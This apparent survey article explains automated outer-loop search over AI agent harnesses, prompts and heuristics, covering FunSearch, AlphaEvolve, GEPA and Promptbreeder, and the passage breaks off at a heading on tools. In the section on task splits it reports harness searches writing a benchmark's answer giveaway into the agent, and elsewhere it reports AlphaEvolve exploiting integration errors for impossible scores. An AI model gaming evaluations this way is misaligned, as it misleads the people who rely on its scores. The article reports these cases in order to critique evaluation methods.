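# Outer-Loop Search over an AI Agent's Tools, Prompts and Heuristics

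## What an outer loop over an agent's components is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, and reading the result of each one before choosing the next. Ordinary software around the model holds the instructions, runs the commands and determines when to stop. An outer loop over an agent's components is an automated search for better versions of that software. A program prompts a language model to write a changed version of some part, runs the agent with the change on a set of tasks, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats. The search usually leaves the language model inside the agent unchanged.

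Engineers have mostly done this work by hand, reading records of failed runs and adjusting prompts and code. Searches over single short programs, such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, automated a narrower version of it. Searching over everything around the model is newer, and Lee, Nair and colleagues think in *Meta-Harness* (2026) that it became practical only around early 2026, once coding agents were good enough to do the rewriting.

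### The agent and its inner loop

The parts are easy to see in mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent. According to its developers' PyPI page, *mini-swe-agent*, the agent's core is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is bash, the standard command line on Linux. When a user gives it a bug report, the program sends the report to the model with standing instructions. The model replies with a little reasoning and a shell command, such as a search for the function the report mentions. The program picks the command out of the reply, runs it, adds the output to the message history and sends the whole history back to the model. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a developer's reading of the code, describes the same cycle, which repeats until the task is complete.

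That cycle is called the inner loop. One pass through a task is a rollout, and the full record of its commands and outputs is a trajectory or trace.

An agent consists of a language model, called the base model, and a harness, which is everything else. Older papers call the harness the scaffold. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes system prompts, tool definitions, memory stores, skill libraries, orchestration code and stopping rules in the harness. Any part that a search may rewrite is a component. Some components are heuristics, which are rules or short programs that guide a decision without guaranteeing the best answer, such as "Stop editing a file after three failed attempts."

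The maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, run many base models inside mini-swe-agent so that only the model varies. An outer loop instead keeps the model fixed and varies the harness around it. A better harness can clearly raise a model's score. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Lee and colleagues list leaderboard results for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine hand-built harnesses, ranging from 58.0% to 81.8%. They could not reproduce the top result from the public code, but the next highest is 75.3%.

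### One turn of the outer loop

The search needs a second model or agent, called the proposer (many papers say "meta agent"), to write the changes. Each version it writes is a candidate. An evaluator, which may be a test suite, a database check or another model acting as judge, scores the candidate's behaviour. An archive stores earlier candidates with their scores.

*StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind built at the software company ServiceNow, for agents that work in office systems such as those for service tickets and invoices. Each turn, the loop first chooses a parent, the version to build on. In the simplest setting, the parent is always the best harness so far, so the search is a hill climb. In a second setting, the archive holds a tree of candidates, and the proposer may extend any branch or merge two. Lee and colleagues set no rule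 for this choice. Their proposer can open the files of any earlier candidate and decide which to build on.

Next the proposer reads the parent's code and traces, looks for a recurring failure and writes a patch. In one of the ServiceNow benchmarks, a strict server rejected tool calls that contained empty values. Accepted edits included code that removes these values before the call reaches the server. The base model kept producing empty values, but they no longer caused the server to reject its calls.

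Running a candidate on many tasks takes a lot of compute, so Esakkiraja and colleagues run smaller checks first. A validator confirms that the patch touches only permitted files and that the agent still runs. Then the proposer names one failing task that the patch should fix. If that task still fails, the loop records a rejection and skips the full evaluation. If it succeeds, the loop tests the patch on a larger set of tasks and keeps it only if the mean score rises, or if the score ties and a secondary measure improves. Otherwise the loop restores the parent. Either way, it records the result in a ledger that the proposer can read on later turns.

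Other groups use different words for much the same procedure. *Scale and Selection* (2026), on robot agents, tests a "champion" harness against one "challenger" per round for 30 rounds. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the agent started with only bash. After the loop had accepted six of nine candidates, the agent had eight more tools and five hooks (code that runs automatically at set moments). Unlike the other projects described here, that one also trained the base model between searches.

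### The objective, with a small example

Lee and colleagues state the goal formally. Let $M$ be the fixed base model, $\mathcal{X}$ a distribution of tasks, and $h$ a harness. Running $M$ inside $h$ on a task $x$ produces a trajectory $\tau$, which varies from run to run because the model's output is partly random. A reward function $r(\tau, x)$ scores the trajectory, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The true score of a harness is its expected reward over all the tasks that might come up and all the ways a run might go:

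$$S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\, r(\tau, x) \mid M, h, x \,\big] \Big], \qquad x \text{ drawn from } \mathcal{X}.$$

The search looks for $h^{*}$, the harness that makes $S(h)$ as large as possible. Nobody can compute this expectation. The loop substitutes an average over $n$ sampled tasks,

$$\hat{S}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(\tau_i, x_i),$$

and much of the difficulty in this field comes from the gap between the two expressions.

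Here is an invented case. A parent harness solves 9 of 20 tasks, and the proposer writes three candidates.

| Candidate | Change | Newly solved | Newly failed | Solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Instruction to run the tests before finishing | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| B | Tool that shows a file with line numbers | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| C | Rule that cuts long command output | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The loop keeps B, whose estimated score is 0.65 compared with the parent's 0.45, and starts the next turn from it. B fails two tasks that the parent solved, but a rule based on the average score allows this. Candidate A may also contain a good idea. A pure hill climb discards A, while a loop with an archive can try that idea later on top of B.

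### Three neighbouring methods

Fine-tuning also improves an agent from experience, but it changes the weights, the numbers inside the base model. A harness edit changes text, which a person can read, undo or use with a different model. Harness search can still resemble fine-tuning. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) uses a schedule like those used in training, lowering the limit on new code the proposer can add from 500 lines in the first iteration to 100 by the fifth.

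*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied harness evolution and fine-tuning to the same models on a travel-planning benchmark. For a model with 4 billion weights, the evolved harness raised the score on unseen tasks from 0.16 to 0.30. Fine-tuning under the original harness raised it to 0.29, and combining the two methods raised it to 0.38. For a model with 9 billion weights, either method alone gave about 0.45, and combining them added nothing. The training data came from runs under the evolved harness, so fine-tuning was partly teaching the models behaviour that the search had already found.

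Test-time scaling uses more computation on each task without changing the weights or the harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its two main forms. In parallel sampling, the agent makes $K$ independent attempts at a task, and either a test or the model's own judgement selects one. In sequential refinement, each attempt starts from a summary of the previous one, along with any test result. Both forms produce an answer to the current task but no reusable component. Chen and colleagues note that refined outputs are lost when the episode ends, while harness changes accumulate. An outer loop therefore runs its search once, whereas test-time scaling repeats its extra computation on every task.

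Outer-loop search and test-time scaling overlap in practice. A proposer can write a harness that samples five answers and takes a majority vote, which is test-time scaling built into a component. Conversely, Wang and colleagues study what they call harness scaling, which revises the harness for one task only. A fair test of an outer loop must therefore give every method the same computation and feedback.

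Genetic programming is the oldest related method. It also keeps a population of programs, scores them and makes new programs from the best, but in its classical form it changes them at random. Mutation replaces a piece of a program with a random piece, and crossover swaps pieces between two parents. These operators ignore what the code means, so most of the new programs are useless and the method needs a very large number of evaluations that each take little compute. Evaluating an agent harness takes too much compute for this. A typical run by Lee and colleagues evaluates about 60 candidates in total, and a single evaluation can generate up to 10 million tokens of logs.

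A language model can read the failed run and write a change aimed at its cause. Lee and colleagues credit Joel Lehman and others with an early proposal, in 2022, to use large models as the mutation and crossover operators. An ablation by Lee and colleagues on text classification suggests that reading the traces of earlier runs helps considerably. The median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy when the proposer saw only the code and scores of earlier candidates, and 50.0% when it also saw their traces. The ablation covered one task family and one proposer, and it did not test a proposer with no information about earlier candidates.

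### Why the loop needs three sets of tasks

The proposer has to see some tasks in detail to diagnose anything. These tasks form the search set, and a score on them is easy to inflate. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, ran three harness-search systems on a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option was a statement that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and this statement was the right answer all 21 times. All three systems found the pattern and wrote it into the harness, which raised the score without making the agent any better at mathematics.

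The loop chooses among candidates by their scores on a selection set whose contents and traces the proposer never reads, which removes the most direct route to this kind of cheating. But choosing the highest scorer introduces another error, because that candidate is likely to have been lucky. If A, B and C in the example each had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best of the three would still solve almost 12 of the 20 tasks on average.

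Tian and colleagues give a general bound. If each score carries random error of scale $s$ (formally, the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $s$), then the best of $K$ candidates overstates its true mean by an expected amount of at most

$$s\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

For three candidates on 20 pass-or-fail tasks, $s$ is about 0.11, which allows an overstatement of up to 17 percentage points. B led its parent by 20 points. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with repeated measurement. Running four rollouts per task instead of one halves the part of $s$ that comes from the model's randomness, but doesn't reduce the error from an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

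So the final measurement needs a held-out set that has influenced neither the writing of candidates nor the choice among them. Wang and colleagues, for instance, split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for search, 10 for selection and 34 for the final test. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) uses the same three-way split, with sets named evolution, validation and test. A gain transfers if it holds on tasks or base models that the search never used.

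Lee and colleagues searched and reported results on the same 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, arguing that splitting such a small and expensive benchmark would materially weaken the search signal. They treated the search as a contest to find one strong configuration and checked the resulting code for leaked task details. This seems a reasonable way to look for a good harness, but the resulting score provides little evidence of how well the harness would do on new tasks.

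Held-out tasks are not a complete safeguard either. The giveaway option in the mathematics benchmark occurred in all three sets. With one small base model, the evolved harness that Ding and colleagues examined correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had the option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. The overall score alone would have looked like evidence that the harness's gains transferred to new questions.

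### Two questions for the evidence

A higher score on the benchmark used for the search is not enough to show that the loop improves performance in a fair comparison. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 on Terminal-Bench 2 with the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues ran the same method on version 2.1, after switching off a part that fetches ready-made harnesses from outside. On their 34 held-out tasks, the average score over three models was 63.2 both before and after the search. Their runs were short and their test set was small, so this result does not show that such searches never work.

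The other question is whether the gains compound, meaning that earlier gains make later ones larger or easier to find. Chen and colleagues note that the idea of each improvement making the next one easier is among the oldest in the field. A loop can improve every round without compounding. If ten patches each add a lasting point and the tenth is as hard to find as the first, the gains have only accumulated. In most of the loops described so far, the proposer stays the same throughout, so a better harness for the task agent does not make the proposer better at writing patches. A self-revising loop, in which the search may also rewrite the proposer, at least offers a direct route to compounding.

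## Searching for heuristics written as programs

Early loops of this kind searched for a single heuristic, written as a short function, rather than a whole harness. Advice such as "save the big gaps for big items" can't be scored, because two people could apply it differently. A function with fixed inputs and outputs specifies exactly what to do, so a computer can run it on a thousand test cases, add up the results and discard any version that crashes. The approach suits problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

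The evolved functions usually contain no language model, so they take little computation to run and often score the same on every run, which removes much of the noise found in agent scores. A function can still overfit its test cases or exploit a faulty evaluator.

### A hand-written rule and an evolved one

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must be placed before the next arrives. Finding the best packing is very hard, so people use simple rules. First fit puts an item in the first bin with enough room. Best fit puts it in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

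In 2024, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used this problem to demonstrate FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They wrote a program, the skeleton, which takes each item in turn and lists the bins that can hold it. The skeleton then calls a function that receives the item's size $a$ and the room $b$ left in each of these bins, and returns a priority for each one. The skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest priority. The search changes only the priority function.

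In this form, best fit is one line of code, $-(b-a)$, and FunSearch started from it. One of the rules it found begins by giving every bin the priority

$$1000 - b(b-a).$$

It then adjusts the bin with the least room, multiplying that bin's priority by $a$ and subtracting $(b-a)^4$.

Suppose an empty bin holds 150, no item is smaller than 20, and an item of size 20 arrives.

| Room left in the bin | Room after adding the item | Priority under best fit | Priority under the evolved rule |
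|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12 | −12 | −8,416 |
| 60 | 40 | −40 | −1,400 |
| 100 | 80 | −80 | −7,000 |
| 150 (empty) | 130 | −130 | −18,500 |

Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 12, which no later item can fill. The evolved rule puts it in the second bin and leaves 40, which a later item can use. In effect, the evolved rule uses the fullest bin only when the fit is tight. If the first bin had 30 units of room instead of 32, its priority would be 4,000, and the item would go there.

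The evaluator scores a rule on the number of bins it uses to pack a whole list of items, not on these priorities. The score is the negative of that number, so using fewer bins gives a higher score. The evaluator then combines the scores from many lists into one.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared the rules by the percentage of bins each used above a theoretical lower bound. On the smallest problems in a standard collection, this excess was 5.81% for best fit and 5.30% for FunSearch. On the largest, it was 4.94% and 2.47%, although the search had used only lists of the smallest size. They ran a separate search on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads. For 100,000 such items, the excess was 3.79% for best fit and 0.03% for FunSearch. The gains carried over to longer lists, but the researchers tested each rule only on the kind of items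 used to evolve it.

The result was also repeatable. All ten runs on the Weibull problem beat both hand-written rules. Their average excess on lists of 10,000 items was 0.44%, somewhat above the 0.32% in the main results but far below best fit's 3.90%. Best fit is a weak baseline, though. Genetic programming had already produced rules that matched it and some that beat it by remembering earlier items. Those systems needed people to choose the rule's building blocks for each problem, whereas FunSearch left that to the language model.

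### How FunSearch runs

Each turn begins with a prompt made almost entirely of code. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function, sorts them by score and labels them version 0 and version 1. It then writes the first line of version 2, with a comment describing it as an improvement on version 1, and leaves the body for the language model to fill in. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this best-shot prompting. They found that two examples worked better than one and adding more helped little.

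The team used Codey, a Google coding model, and kept its weights fixed. They chose it for speed rather than quality, and their results took on the order of a million samples. The evaluator runs each new function under time and memory limits, discards it if it fails, and otherwise sends it to the archive.

The archive consists of separate populations called islands, which all start with the same initial function. Both examples in a prompt come from one island, and the new function goes back to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best function and empties the worse half. It restarts each emptied island with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. Without islands, descendants of an early leader could fill the whole archive, even if they had little room for improvement. Islands let several lines of functions develop separately, and the resets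 move computation to the lines that are doing well.

Within an island, FunSearch groups functions that have identical scores on every test input, since they probably behave alike. It picks group $i$, whose overall score is $s_i$, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of functions in the island, and $T_0$ and $N$ are constants. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups score 10 and 11, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked at $T = 1$, and about 148 times as likely at $T = 0.2$. As the island grows, $T$ falls and the search concentrates on its best functions. Each time the island has gained $N$ functions, $T$ jumps back to $T_0$ and the search spreads out again. Within the chosen group, shorter functions have better odds.

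The same procedure also produced a new mathematical result. A cap set is a collection of points, each with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. It did so by evolving a priority function that set the order in which a simple skeleton program added points. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large, so a few repeat runs would probably all fail.

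On a related problem, the researchers read an evolved function and noticed an unexpected symmetry. They restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, which the loop could not have done by itself, and this let the search handle larger cases. It raised a lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also removed parts of FunSearch to see which ones mattered. The full system solved a hard test problem in two of five runs. With one example per prompt instead of two, it succeeded once. It never succeeded with a single island or without the skeleton. With only five runs, the difference between two successes and one could be chance, but the average scores suggest that the skeleton was particularly important.

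In another test, the researchers replaced the language model with random edits of the kind used in genetic programming. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run fell at least 240 points short of the 3,003-point target. These results were clearly worse than the language model's, but closer to the target than the researchers had expected. The skeleton and the selection process evidently contributed a good deal to the search's performance.

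### What AlphaEvolve changed

FunSearch could evolve only 10 to 20 lines of Python, and each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language. Its evaluations can take hours on many machines. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, because it uses stronger models and gives them more information.

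The user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies an evaluator. On each turn, AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from its database, along with several other programs as inspiration. It assembles a prompt from their code, scores and outputs, plus any background from the user, such as equations or research papers. To vary the prompts, it can choose at random between alternative wordings. It can also have a model write some of the instructions, which it evolves in a separate database. Evolving these instructions makes AlphaEvolve a self-revising loop in a small way, since they are part of the proposer.

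The model usually answers with a diff, a list of edits to the parent program. Each edit copies the exact lines to change and gives their replacement, and ordinary software makes the swap. In one run, an edit replaced a standard training method with a variant that also keeps the parameters small. If the program is short, the model can rewrite all of it instead.

Two models share the writing. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, produces many candidates, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes occasional better ones.

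Like the ServiceNow loop, AlphaEvolve runs quick tests first and gives the full evaluation only to programs that pass them. Suppose the quick tests take a minute, the full evaluation takes an hour, and one candidate in ten passes the quick tests. Then 1,000 candidates take about 117 hours of computation instead of 1,000. However, the loop also discards any program that does badly on easy cases but would have done well on hard ones.

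The database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates by their features as well as their scores. MAP-Elites divides each feature's range into intervals, which together form a grid, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as example features. A short program with a score of 80 can then survive alongside a long one with a score of 90, because the algorithm compares it only with other short programs. Islands alone don't preserve these particular differences, since they keep populations apart whether or not their programs differ. Novikov and colleagues do not explain in detail how AlphaEvolve combines the two methods.

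They tested the design on the search for faster matrix multiplication. Performance fell when they used only a small model, removed the background information, stopped evolving the instructions, or allowed changes to only one function instead of the whole file. It also fell when they gave the model the same starting program every time. Removing the background information and reusing the same starting program had similar effects on a geometry problem. Each curve is an average of three runs, and both problems come from mathematics, so the tests are weak evidence of which parts would matter for an agent's harness.

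### Results in mathematics and in data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The previous best method for such matrices, which follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needs 49. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in all. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues report that it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, where the previous best was 592.

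These results need no held-out set. Anyone can check that the 48 multiplications give the right answer, however many failed attempts came before.

A heuristic for future cases does need a further test, and AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres had one. The rule ranks the machines that could run a new job, which is bin packing with two kinds of room. If the job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processing capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the machine's priority is

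$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The last two terms favour machines where the shares are nearly equal. With $c = m = 0.5$, the priority is −3, while with $c = 0.2$ and $m = 0.8$, it is −5.25. A job placed on the second machine would use up most of that machine's memory and leave idle processors that no other job could use.

AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator that used records of past workloads. Engineers tested it on more recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across Google's data centres. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is better evidence of transfer than there is for most harness searches, although it comes from Google's own report.

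AlphaEvolve's other engineering results vary in strength. It made one configuration of a key operation in language models run 32% faster, and human experts confirmed that the new code was correct. It also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, but Google's existing design tools found the same saving independently. It sped up the training of Gemini as well, which is relevant to whether such gains compound.

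### Evolving programs that search

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports the results, including failures, of trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most cases AlphaEvolve matched the best known result, and in several it found a better one.

For most of these problems, they did not ask for a program that writes down a solution, because a call to a language model is slow and expensive, while scoring a mathematical object may take a tiny fraction of a second. If each call produces only one object, an ordinary search that makes random changes can try far more objects for the same money.

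In what the researchers call search mode, each candidate is a search heuristic. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. If scoring an object takes a ten-thousandth of a second, a heuristic written in one model call can try a million objects in those 100 seconds. Each new heuristic can also start from the best object found so far. Heuristics that search broadly tend to score best early in a run, while later the best are usually those that make fine adjustments to an already good object.

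The team came to this idea after another approach failed on the first problem they tried. They had asked AlphaEvolve to propose a mathematical function directly. Since model calls were the bottleneck, they made the evaluator score thousands of simple variations of each proposal. But they had fixed the list of variations in advance, so AlphaEvolve could not improve it. AlphaEvolve also kept finding irregular functions that received impossibly high scores because of errors in the numerical integration.

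Georgiev and colleagues describe the evolution of search methods as a new form of recursion, but the recursion is limited because the evolved heuristics do not write AlphaEvolve's next candidates. A heuristic also may not be useful elsewhere. For example, one that scores well by improving a nearly finished object may do badly when it starts from scratch.

To get something reusable, the researchers switched to a generalizer mode, in which a program must produce a solution for any problem size and is scored on its average performance over many sizes. This was harder, but it led to new constructions of Kakeya sets in three, four and five dimensions. These sets contain a line in every direction, and the gains were in the smaller terms of the formulas for their size. AlphaEvolve often wrote more general programs when the researchers showed it only its earlier solutions for small sizes than when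 they showed it all of them.

The following results give an idea of the range. In each problem, the aim is to push a numerical bound up or down.

| Problem | Better direction | Best result from elsewhere | AlphaEvolve | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Down | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | After the team described a known method of optimisation |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Up | 0.9016 | 0.961 | A quick run reached 0.8962; the team ran it longer after others reached 0.9016 |
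| Difference bases | Down | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Only after the team supplied code for a known construction |
| Uncertainty principle | Down | 0.3102 | 0.3216 | Fell short |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | Up | 1.5675 (proven optimum) | 1.533 | 1.5080 in search mode; 1.533 in generalizer mode with hints |

Hints also made a large difference on other problems. For a problem about Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve did not match the known result unaided. The team then told it only that a construction of a certain size existed, and it found several. In a version of the Kakeya needle problem, it produced a general method as good as the published one only after the prompt described that method. Georgiev and colleagues found that experts on a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. They think it is good at finding the right combination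 of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool when progress needs a new insight.

Some of the successes involved little searching. On several classical inequalities with known solutions, AlphaEvolve produced the right formula within one or two steps, which the researchers attributed to the language model recognising the problem. The many cases where it matched the best known result therefore overstate what the search can discover, and the new records are better evidence.

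The study also compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On the first autocorrelation problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost far less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On the Nikodym problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in some calls to a cheap model sometimes worked better than using the strong one alone, perhaps because it added variety.

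### Later systems and general release

Several groups have since built open versions of the loop. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer samples. It compares each new program with those already in the archive and rejects close copies before evaluating them. It also tracks which language models have recently produced improvements and sends them more of its requests. EvoX (2026) makes a larger change by evolving the rules for choosing parents and asking for variations along with the programs. FunSearch keeps those rules fixed.

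It is hard to say how much such changes help. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another open, island-based system and compared it, at matched budgets, with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. CodeEvolve did better than both on six of nine problems. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, and results on nine problems cannot show which design feature made the difference.

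*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) introduced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025, and the service became generally available on Google Cloud on July 9, 2026. According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), a customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The customer's software requests new candidates from Google, runs and scores them on any machine the customer chooses, and sends back the scores.

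Google's announcement includes results from early customers. The logistics company FM Logistic reports a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routing over a method it had already optimised. The retailer Coolblue cut the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% in 200 iterations. The payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of a machine-learning pipeline after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Google selected these testimonials, and they leave out failed projects and most details of testing. They still make it plausible that the method works on ordinary engineering problems as well as on mathematics.

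Writing a good evaluator still takes human effort. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scores to guide the search towards valid solutions.

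## Searching for prompts and tools

Unlike the packing rules that FunSearch evolved, a prompt has an effect only through a language model, which may follow an instruction, misread it or ignore it. Like those rules, a tool is ordinary code, but it helps only if the agent decides to call it and calls it correctly.

### Evolving the instructions that edit prompts

Early automatic searches over prompts soon stopped finding improvements. Automatic Prompt Engineer, for example, levelled off after about three rounds. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this in *Promptbreeder* by keeping a varied population of prompts and evolving the editing instructions along with them.

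Each member of Promptbreeder's population contains task-prompts, which go with the question, and a mutation-prompt, which tells a model how to rewrite a task-prompt. A simple mutation-prompt is "Make a variant of the prompt." If $P$ is a task-prompt, $M$ a mutation-prompt and $H$ a fixed instruction for improving mutation-prompts, the two basic edits are

$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M),$$

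where the plus sign joins two pieces of text. Promptbreeder repeatedly picks two members of the population, compares their scores on 100 training questions, and replaces the loser with an edited copy of the winner. A typical run had 50 members and lasted 20 to 30 generations.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best evolved prompt scored 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L model, compared with 80.2% for another automatic search and 60.5% for a well-known hand-written method. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which a human engineer probably wouldn't have tried.

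Fernando and colleagues found that removing any of the self-revising parts nearly always hurt performance. But the most useful part was a step at the start of the run, in which the model rewrites the task description in its own words. That step happens once, so its benefit is not evidence that the mutation-prompts kept getting better at producing improvements.

### How GEPA learns from failed runs

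Promptbreeder edits prompts without looking at why they failed, whereas *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses the failures to guide its search. *GEPA* works on systems with several modules, each of which calls a language model with its own prompt. For example, a system that answers questions from Wikipedia may have one module that summarises the articles found so far and another that writes the next search query.

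On each turn, GEPA selects a parent from its pool of candidates and one module to change, rotating through the modules. It runs the parent on three training tasks and records the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs. The evaluator returns a score and, where possible, written feedback, such as a compiler error or a list of articles the system failed to find.

A language model then reads the module's current prompt, the traces and the feedback. It works out which instructions led to success or failure and writes a new prompt. GEPA reruns the system on the same three tasks. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the new candidate to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise it drops the change.

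In the Wikipedia system, the prompt for the second search began as a single line asking for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. The evolved prompt explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question asks about, and that the second should look for what is missing. In the prompt's example, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region.

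### Choosing parents by their best tasks

GEPA uses a Pareto rule to choose parents. For each task in the selection set, it finds every candidate with the top score. It then removes any candidate that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It picks a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the top score.

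Here is an invented case with scores from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Tasks with top score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1 | 25% |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 2 | 50% |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 1 | 25% |

A hill climb would always build on X, which has the best average. GEPA builds on Y half the time. It also sometimes builds on Z despite its poor average, because Z does something on task 3 that the others don't, and a later edit may keep that strength while fixing the rest. If X had scored 0.2 on task 3 instead of 0.6, Y would have dominated it, and GEPA would have dropped X and chosen Y two-thirds of the time. GEPA uses this rule only to choose parents. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the best average.

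Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others on four benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The Pareto rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the best four. When scores are noisy, however, one lucky run on a task that every other candidate fails is enough to keep a poor candidate in the Pareto rule's pool.

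### GEPA and reinforcement learning

The study's best-known result is a comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO makes a group of attempts at the same task and changes the model's weights to favour those that score above the rest of the group. In the comparison, it used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B on held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
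|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions about output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping personal data from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
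| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO, and needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The rollout figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidates rather than to learn from failures.

The comparison is not a fair test of the two methods in general. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's lead was largest, its feedback named the articles that the system had missed, while GRPO learned only from scores. The rollout counts also leave out the calls GEPA makes to write new prompts. In addition, 24,000 rollouts is modest for reinforcement learning, since the same paper notes that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands. Still, the result shows that written feedback can be very valuable when rollouts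 are scarce. GRPO's lead on AIME is weak evidence against this, because six points on a 30-question test is less than two questions.

GEPA's comparison with other prompt optimisers is better controlled. On GPT-4.1 mini, the original prompts averaged 53.0 across the six benchmarks. TextGrad, which also learns from written feedback, raised this to 59.1, and GEPA raised it to 65.2. The two optimisers had about the same number of rollouts and the same feedback, except that TextGrad could not use feedback on individual modules. Prompts that GEPA evolved on the weaker Qwen model still raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0.

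GEPA's smallest gain on Qwen, 1.7 points, was on IFBench, the benchmark whose test set deliberately used kinds of instruction absent from the search. This suggests that some of what GEPA learns is specific to the tasks used in the search, though one benchmark isn't enough to establish this.

### Why a tool is different from a prompt

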